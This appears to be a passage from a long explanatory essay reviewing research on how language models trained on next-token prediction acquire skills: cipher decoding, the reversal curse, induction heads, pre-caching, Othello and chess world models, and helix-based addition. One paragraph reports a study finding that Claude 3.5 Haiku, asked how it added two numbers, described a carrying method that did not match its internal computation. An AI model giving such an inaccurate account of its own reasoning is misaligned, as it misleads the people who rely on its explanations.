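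Arithmetic is a favourable case because its rules show up entirely in how the symbols combine. The octopus also has less to learn from than a modern model, because it has overheard only two people, whereas the web has plenty of advice about bears. The objection is stronger for things that people seldom write down, but the training text gives a model little incentive to learn those anyway.

### Accuracy that depends on the answer

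If prediction shapes a model's skills, it should also shape its mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with tasks where the probability of the answer shouldn't matter. One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

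How common the task was also mattered. People often use rot-13 to hide spoilers on the web, but a shift of 12 is over 100 times rarer. GPT-4 correctly decoded a rot-13 message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same message encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of likely answers with Bayes' rule:

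P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

A system that decodes perfectly assigns zero to the first factor for every answer but one, so the second factor makes no difference. If the decoding is imperfect, several answers remain possible, and the system tends to choose the most plausible sentence. This is sensible for a predictor, since most sentences people encode in rot-13 are plausible. So these errors support the incentive argument. But they also show that GPT-4 had not learned the general procedure, which works equally well on any letters.

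McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them, and they used simple prompts. They later retested some of the tasks on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Reasoning training had reduced these differences in difficulty but not removed them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports large improvements, especially on rare versions of tasks. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%). But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it generally wrote more reasoning when the answer was unlikely. When they made alphabetical sorting harder, the model again did better in the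 usual order than in reverse. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) also found that several models handled ciphers better with English words than with nonsense.

### A task that ordinary training fails to teach

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) challenged the second premise. They designed a simple task that a model could do and would be rewarded for doing, but that next-token training didn't teach.

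The task uses a star-shaped network of numbered points, with several arms of equal length leading out from a centre. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, the number of the centre and the number at the end of one arm. It must write out the path from the centre to that end. The easy method is to work backwards from the end, because each point has only one link leading towards the centre.

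During training, however, the model always has the correct path in its input, up to the point it has to predict. It can therefore predict every point from the second one on the arm onwards by looking up which link starts at the previous point. Only the first step out of the centre requires tracing the whole arm.

The models learned the shortcut but not the first step. They fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new networks of the same shape they found the right path no more often than by guessing, which is one time in five when there are five arms. If the researchers started a model on the wrong arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end. Transformers, including a pre-trained GPT-2, failed this way, and so did Mamba, which has a different architecture. The models learned the task much better when they had to write the path backwards.

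With five arms, choosing the right one would lower the loss by 1.61 nats, as much as choosing with certainty among the five suspects in the novel. But partial progress doesn't lower the loss here as it does in addition, where learning to find just the hundreds already helps. A model that traces four of the five links is no better at choosing the arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training must then search blindly for the whole procedure. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations to search.

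Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed the failure on networks of only nine points, but argued that it does not show a basic flaw in next-token prediction. Small changes made the task learnable. One was to hide or replace some of the earlier points on the path during training. The shortcut then often failed, so the model had to learn to trace short stretches of the path, which are parts of the full task. The changes worked less well on larger networks. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) changed the training objective instead. Its model also learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear. It solved networks with five arms perfectly, while the model with ordinary training did not.

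Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects story-writing. Their example is a novel that opens with a conflict and only later gives the backstory that resolves it, so the author has to settle the backstory before writing the opening. They didn't test this, and Frydenlund considers the conjecture unfounded or at least very limited. Ordinary text also differs from the puzzle in that much of it includes the working before the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical results in which such intermediate steps make otherwise unlearnable tasks learnable. Still, the experiment shows that an incentive and a capable network are not enough by themselves.

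### Facts learned in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the researchers trained models on facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". When the prompt gave the description and had the model fill in the name, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

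A person who knows the first fact also knows the second, but the training sentence rewards the model only for predicting the film from the director, because the director's name comes first. If the training objective causes this gap, a different objective should help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, a next-token model, with GLM, which learns by filling in blanks. On one test of reversed facts, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%.

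More text alone doesn't solve the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that it persists even with trillions of training tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few things come up constantly and most come up rarely, so a rare fact may never appear in the other order. Their models did much better on reversed facts when also trained on each text backwards, with names kept intact.

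*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes that models fail to reverse facts because they represent the same person inconsistently when reading the name as a subject and when predicting it as an object. Networks redesigned around this idea could reverse facts, but the design relied on people specifying where the concepts were.

### What the objective guarantees

The next-token objective rewards any skill that improves prediction. If two models predict text equally well except that only one can do the sums in it, that model will have the lower loss. Training may still fail to produce the skill, as it did with the star-shaped networks.

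A model may also learn a skill in a form that only works on common cases. If its method of addition works for common numbers but fails on rare ones, fixing the method reduces the loss very little, because the rare numbers seldom appear. Some language models have shown this pattern in arithmetic, making more errors on numbers that are rare in text. Sutskever, who made a strong case for prediction in 2023, has since stressed this weakness, saying in a later interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

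## What in the transformer lets general skills form?

To learn a general skill from next-token training, a network has to turn many small corrections into one reusable routine. The transformer's design helps because it applies the same weights to every token of every document, and attention lets later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones. Its main limitation is that the number of layers restricts how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it outputs a token.

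### The same weights at every position

A transformer uses the same weights for recipes and court rulings, and for the tenth token and the thousandth (apart from some weights in older models that mark position). Suppose a model has to predict the result of 27 + 48 in a bank statement and of 36 + 57 in a child's homework. Training on either sum adjusts the same weights. Storing "27 + 48 = 75" helps only with the first sum, while learning to carry a ten helps with both. Every sum in the training text that needs a carry therefore reinforces the general routine. This gives the routine an advantage over memorisation, though a large network has room for both.

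Sharing weights also spreads a skill to places where the next prediction doesn't need it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied this with a small transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello to predict which moves were legal next. At any moment, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The researchers could still read the state of those squares from the model's internal vectors, but less reliably than that of the squares that mattered.

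To find out why, they repeated the training and split each update into three parts. The direct part came from the next prediction at the position they were examining, and the pre-cached part came from later positions that used that position's vector through attention. The shared part was everything else, from calculations that bypassed the vector but used the same weights. For squares that didn't affect the next move, the shared part had the most influence (a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.9 on the researchers' scale), the pre-cached part had less (0.6 to 3.1), and the direct part had no measurable influence. The model seems to track these squares mostly because the same weights have to track them at other points in the game, when those squares do affect the next move.

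### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Errors on later tokens also train earlier computation. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and let θᵢ be the copy of the weights that the network uses at position i. The gradient, which determines the direction of each update, is

∇L = Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θᵢ} ℓⱼ

The terms with j = i train the network to predict the token immediately after position i, and the terms with j > i train it to make its computation at position i useful for later predictions. The copies all share the same weights, so training adds the terms together.

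*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) investigates how much models depend on the terms with j > i. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that a later position will need, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. With *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful at later positions too. For example, registering that the subject is plural after "The keys" helps predict "are" as the next word. The same information helps predict "are" later in "The keys that my brother lost are", so it is a breadcrumb. Starting on a multiplication before the question has ended would be pre-caching.

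To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the terms where j > i. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but errors at later positions don't train it to prepare anything at earlier ones. The difference in loss between a normal and a myopic model therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

They first invented a task that should require it. The model receives random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, each with a switch. When the switch is off, it must output the current number. When the switch is on, it must output

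sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer transformer. Computing one sine at each position and adding them up later is much easier, and the normally trained models did this. With the switch on 30% of the time, normal training reached a loss of 0.003, compared with 1.03 for myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero. When the switch was on only 1% of the time, the model still computed the sines, although about nine in ten were never needed.

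Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching in ordinary text. They trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on 64-token passages. The loss was 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 for a model that couldn't read earlier tokens. The myopic model thus got 94% of the benefit of context from breadcrumbs alone. It was slightly better than the normal model at the beginning of a text, where there was little earlier work to use.

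In the Pythia family of open models, pre-caching mattered more as size increased from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These runs started from normally trained models, so they didn't measure how well a large myopic model could learn from scratch. Models are now far larger, and researchers have since found one that chooses a rhyme before it writes the line.

Rofin and colleagues found a bigger gap than GPT-2's in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for normal training and 3.29 for myopic training. Part of the difference may come from their stricter method, which also stopped later errors from training the weights that prepare a vector for attention to read. Wu and colleagues had left those weights trainable. Even so, the myopic models represented grammar about as well as the normal ones. Pre-caching mattered more for how well a model represented its position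 in the story.

Rofin and colleagues also examined Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Features that affected later predictions unusually strongly, relative to the next one, often had to do with code or other formal text. But these features contributed less than others to the information about upcoming tokens that researchers can extract from the model's vectors. Most of that information may be breadcrumbs, by-products of predicting the next token. Extracting a future token from the vectors is therefore not good evidence that the model computed something specifically to predict it.

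### How an induction head works

The induction head is one of the best-understood routines that attention makes possible. An attention head compares a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from each earlier position, and reads most from the positions where the two match. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, then other tokens, then A again. Two heads in different layers can work together to predict B:

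1. At the position of B, a *previous-token head* copies information about A into B's vector. That vector now records that the token is B and that A came before it.
2. At the second A, an *induction head* in a later layer looks for a position whose vector records that A came before it. It finds B.
3. The induction head copies the identity of B into the current vector, which makes B more probable as the next token.

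The routine works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training, so it isn't a stored table of common phrases. Learning it helps the model predict much of its training text. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that a model could correctly predict 31.7% of the tokens in one 41.7-billion-token training set by copying from an earlier match in the same text.

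One toy task in Rofin and colleagues' study shows how this depends on pre-caching. Their model read random tokens and then had to predict those that had most often followed "A". It needed to mark each token with its predecessor, as in an induction head, but the mark didn't help predict the next random token. Myopic models never learned the task. In ordinary text, the previous token usually helps predict the next one, so a previous-token head could form there without pre-caching.

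### Evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In-context learning, measured by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, improved sharply in the same window. The difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their in-context learning remained weak.

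The errors changed as one would expect if the models had learned to copy. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "Dursley" once the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

The timing doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. The models might have learned at that point to combine layers in general, which would have made many other mechanisms possible too. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key could include some of the key before it:

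new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

The model learned a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. This change makes a previous-token head unnecessary, so an induction head can form in a single layer. One-layer models with the change developed strong in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without the change.

They also switched off individual heads in trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models that also had feed-forward blocks, the experiment showed that these heads contributed, but it was less clear that they did most of the work. The researchers didn't run this test on their largest models. Their own ratings of the evidence reflect this:

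| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence for large models included examples from a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that copied random sequences also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another helped label lines in a list by the kinds of words they contained, such as 0 for a month and an animal or 1 for a month and a fruit. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same kind. So the same head can copy exact tokens and match more abstract patterns, but a few examples aren't enough to establish how much in-context learning works this way.

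Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified transformer, the time induction heads take to form grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context length would therefore make them take about four times as long to form.

### Function-vector heads

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much a model's predictions improve over the course of a long text, while Brown and colleagues had measured GPT-3's accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt. A model can get better at predicting a long text by copying repeated names without getting better at working out a task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that different heads matter for the two measures.

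They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output represents the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, then inserted that average while the model processed a prompt with its example answers shuffled. If the right answer became more probable, the head had supplied information about the task that the shuffled examples no longer gave.

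In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than removing induction heads. Some heads scored highly as both, so Yin and Steinhardt also removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, this did about as little harm as removing random heads. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with size. The original claim about large models therefore looks wrong for learning a task from examples, even if induction heads account for much of a model's ability to use repetition in a long text.

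Induction heads may still be a step towards the more general mechanism. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the network learn the more complex one, though they didn't test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

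Some tasks still depend heavily on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences that they had to learn to predict from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

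### Depth and written reasoning

Ordinary one-layer transformers can't form induction heads because the search for "the token after A" needs information that an earlier layer has stored. More generally, each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so a transformer with L layers gets at most L rounds of reading from other positions before it outputs a token.

Suppose a text describes five cups and a long list of swaps, and the model must give the final order. Carrying out the swaps one at a time takes one round per swap. A faster method combines neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. This handles 64 swaps in 6 rounds, so a transformer can sometimes do more steps than it has layers. But because the number of layers is fixed, this method still fails on a long enough list.

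William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal formalized this limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They assumed that a transformer has a fixed number of layers and that the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Such a transformer, whatever its weights, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve with a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that the cup problem for lists of any length is outside this class.

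Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit. If the model writes the order of the cups after each swap, it only has to apply the next swap to the order it just wrote. Each new token enters the network at the first layer, so the model can use all its layers again for the next step. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that if the number of written steps is proportional to the length of the input, a transformer can do any yes-or-no task that needs one pass through the input and a fixed amount of memory, which includes the cup problem. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If it grows only logarithmically, the extra steps add little.

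These proofs assume a slightly modified transformer and show only that suitable weights exist. Training may still fail to find those weights, as ordinary training did on Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped puzzle.

Each token of written reasoning also carries little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token holds at most about 17 bits, while the vector that produced it has thousands of numbers. Later positions can still read the earlier vectors, but only in layers above the ones that computed them. To use a result in lower layers, the model has to write it out as text.

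Meaningless filler tokens give the model more positions at which to work in parallel, but they don't provide this return path. Multiplication experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that the model needs pre-caching to use these extra positions. Without pre-caching, computation at a filler token would get no training signal from the answer that follows.

### Do other architectures learn the same skills?

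Like transformers, recurrent networks share weights across positions, but they read text one token at a time and keep what they need in a fixed-size memory. State-space models such as Mamba are a modern variant designed for faster training. If general skills came only from attention, these models should lack them.

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) by training transformers and state-space models with 8 billion parameters on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure state-space models matched or beat the transformers on many tasks, but did worse on those that relied heavily on copying or in-context learning, such as looking up a number in a phone book in the prompt. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks tested.

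This weakness makes sense because a fixed memory can't hold an arbitrarily long text exactly. A transformer keeps a vector for every earlier token, which takes more computation as the text grows. But the difference may depend on only a small part of the network. Bick, Xing and Gu, in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), found that transformers and state-space models retrieve information in a similar way, with one kind of head gathering the relevant pieces from the text and another combining them. The state-space models did this less sharply, and replacing a single such head with attention improved their retrieval. In-context learning therefore doesn't require a transformer, though attention makes it easier to retrieve exact details.

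Processing tokens in order doesn't by itself free state-space models from the depth limit. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that Mamba and similar models fall within TC⁰, the same class as transformers. Their update from one token to the next is simple enough that a shallow circuit can combine many updates at once. Older recurrent networks with more complex updates can track the cups through a list of any length, but they are slower to train because their steps are harder to run in parallel. Mamba also fails on the star-shaped puzzle, which suggests that the training objective causes that failure rather than attention.

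Attention can even be a disadvantage. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) identify learning attention patterns as a bottleneck for several skills. They compared a transformer with MLP-Mixer, which moves information between positions with a small feed-forward network instead of attention. In their task, each output bit depended on a few input bits whose positions stayed fixed throughout training. MLP-Mixer learned which positions mattered about ten times better than the transformer. This single artificial task suited a network that always combines the same positions. In ordinary text, a name or a fact can appear anywhere, so a model has to use the content to find it.

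## What has been found inside models trained to predict text?

Researchers have also found structures larger than induction heads inside trained models, including a record of the pieces on a game board and a method for adding numbers. Many of these findings come from *toy models*, small networks that researchers train on one narrow task so that they know exactly what the task requires the network to represent. Toy models can show that next-token training is able to build a structure, but researchers need a base model to show that ordinary text leads to one. It is harder to tell what produced a structure in a chat model, because it may have come from the later training.

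### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small program trained to read a fact from a network's internal vectors. To find out whether a chess model represents the position of the white queen, a researcher runs the model on thousands of games, records the vectors at one layer, and fits a probe that predicts the queen's square from the vector. The researcher then tests the probe on other games. A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the numbers in the vector, so it has little capacity to compute the position itself. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can read more complicated encodings, but it may also do more of the computation itself.

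An accurate probe shows only that the vectors contain the information. Even an untrained network preserves some information about its input, so researchers compare probe results from trained and untrained networks. A trained network may also contain information that its later layers ignore.

An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes the vector to represent the queen on another square, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the predicted moves fit the new position. If they do, the representation affects what the model predicts. An intervention is therefore stronger evidence than a probe, which can only find a correlation.

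### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a toy model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model's vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The researchers did not tell it the rules or which squares were next to each other.

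Whether a move is legal in Othello depends on the colours of the discs, which depend on all the earlier moves. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It hadn't simply memorised the games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

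They then probed the model for the colour of the disc on each square. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, against about 26% for an untrained network.

For the intervention, Li and colleagues altered the model's vectors until the probe's output showed a different state for a single square. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of wrong or missing moves from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised the right moves for those boards, because they never occurred in its training games.

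Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A black disc therefore changes from "mine" to "yours" after every move, even if nothing happens to it, and a linear probe for "black" would have to treat the same number in opposite ways on alternate turns. When Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy reached 99.6%. They could also change a disc's recorded owner by adding a fixed direction to the vectors, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

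The board record doesn't explain all of the model's predictions. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could sometimes read the full set of legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board. Few squares are empty late in a game, and most of those are legal moves, so the model may be using simpler clues. Editing the board record still changed the model's predictions in these positions, which suggests it uses more than one method.

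*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the test to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, trained to predict Othello moves. The paper reports up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision. The result therefore extends beyond one small network, but all seven models learned the board from Othello games, not from ordinary text.

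### Chess models and player skill

Random games have no strategy, so Othello-GPT only had to learn which moves were legal. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained toy models with 25 million and 50 million parameters on 16 million games that people had played on the chess website Lichess. The models predicted game records one character at a time. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% when applied to an untrained network.

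Karvonen tested the board representation by deleting a piece that the model was about to move. He subtracted the direction for that piece from the model's vectors but left the written moves unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the larger model's moves in 5,000 positions were legal on a board without that piece, because the model often moved the missing piece. With the edit, 92% were legal. But the edit also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

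Estimating the players' skill also helps a model predict moves in human games, since beginners and experts often make different moves in the same position. A probe on the larger model distinguished games by weaker players (rated below 1550) from games by stronger players (rated above 2050) with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for an untrained network. Karvonen then calculated the average difference between the model's vectors in strong and weak players' games. He added or subtracted this "skill vector" while the model played against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting.

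| Starting position | Win rate (%) | With skill vector added | With skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard board | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

Adding the vector hardly helped on a standard board, but it multiplied the win rate by 2.6 after a random opening. The skill probe had classified 99.4% of games with random openings as played by weak players. Karvonen suggests that the model was therefore predicting weak moves, and that the vector restored some of its strength. If he is right, the stronger play was a latent ability. Next-token training rewards predicting the most likely move, which is not always the best move the model could find.

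### Adding numbers on a circle

The evidence on arithmetic begins with toy models that learned modular addition, in which totals wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that nine plus five is two. In 2023, Nanda and other colleagues proposed that some one-layer transformers do this by placing each number on a circle and adding the angles. Each hour on a 12-hour clock covers 30 degrees, so nine is at 270 degrees and five is at 150. The sum is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

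A network that stores the sine and cosine of each angle can combine them with standard identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Researchers call this method the "Clock" algorithm. Others found that some one-layer transformers do the same task with a different method, which they named "Pizza", so a task doesn't determine which method a network learns.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found signs of the Clock algorithm in three base models with 6 billion to 8 billion parameters. They tested all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0%. Ordinary sums don't wrap round, but the models still represented numbers partly with circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe the vector for a number a well with nine quantities. One was a itself, and the others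 were

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

T is how far one counts before returning to the same point on the circle. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like the thread of a screw, so the whole structure is called a generalized helix.

For 36 + 59, the circle with T = 10 gives the last digit of the answer. On it, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. The T = 100 circle would be enough if the angles were exact, but 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. On the T = 10 circle they are 36 degrees apart, so a little noise is less likely to change the last digit.

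To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with a different first number, then replaced that number's internal vector with the helix for the original number. This raised the original answer's score, which the model converts into a probability, by 7.21. Inserting the original number's real vector raised it by 8.34, and inserting a polynomial with the same number of terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. The helix's nine quantities therefore contain most of what GPT-J uses from the first number.

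In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy both numbers to the last position. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the total, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles, so the trigonometric identity is still a hypothesis. The helix for the total had less influence on Llama 3.1-8B than on the other two models. For some other tasks, such as dividing by 5 or multiplying by 1.5, the helix captured the relevant information less well than a general statistical summary of the vectors, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too. The models learned to represent numbers on circles from training on general text, without anyone designing them to do so.

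### Parallel pathways in a chat model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using 30 million "features", internal variables that often correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced one another, then tested the result by suppressing or activating those features in the original model. They got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

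For 36 + 59, they found two groups of features that worked in parallel:

1. On the rough pathway, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the exact pathway, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. The two results together made 95 the most probable answer.

"Near 92" is an approximate label. If it covers 88 to 97, for example, then 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5, so the model doesn't have to carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens column. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They point out that a model learns to give explanations by imitating the ones in its training text, which is a separate process from learning to add.

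The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal was founded ended in 9, so the publication year of volume 36 has to end in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with the ones for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Addition can therefore help predict ordinary text, such as a citation, that doesn't contain an explicit sum, though the study didn't establish at which stage of training the features formed.

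Other features were shared between languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and most of the main features were the same in all three. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language.

The model could also combine two facts without writing out the step between them. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with California's, it answered Sacramento. Both this general two-step reasoning and a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin contributed to the original answer.

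### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The same study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it sometimes selects a rhyme in advance. The researchers asked it to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line ended with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

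These features also influenced the words in between. The ones for "rabbit" made a comparison more likely, which helped produce "like" earlier in the line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with a word that led towards "habit". In this example, the intervention changed the final word only when they made it at the line break. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases.

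The study found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. The method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. The planning looks like a form of pre-caching. Next-token training could reward it, since the web contains plenty of rhyming verse, and so could reinforcement learning, which scores whole responses. The experiment used a finished chat model, so it can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

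### A workspace in the middle layers

A more recent Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), argues that language models have developed a larger unplanned structure, similar in function to the global workspace proposed in a theory of the brain. In that theory, a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic.

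The Jacobian lens measures how changes in a model's internal activity affect what it eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), this identifies the concepts the model is ready to put into words. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache place this reportable part of the activity in a band of intermediate layers.

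For emergent capabilities, the interesting claim is that training produced a common format for concepts that the model can report. Whether this format deserves comparison with consciousness is a separate question. But Claude is a chat model, and training it to answer questions might encourage such a format. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary isn't an independent replication, because they wrote it while exchanging queries with Anthropic about a report that was still changing.

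### Does a model add with an algorithm or with many narrow rules?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four base models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, do arithmetic. They argued that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each cover some of the problems, rather than memorising answers or following a general algorithm.

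Nikankin and colleagues' main example is 226 − 68 in Llama 3-8B. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each one makes the correct answer, 158, slightly more likely, and together they make it the model's top prediction. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour on each type of calculation. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule.

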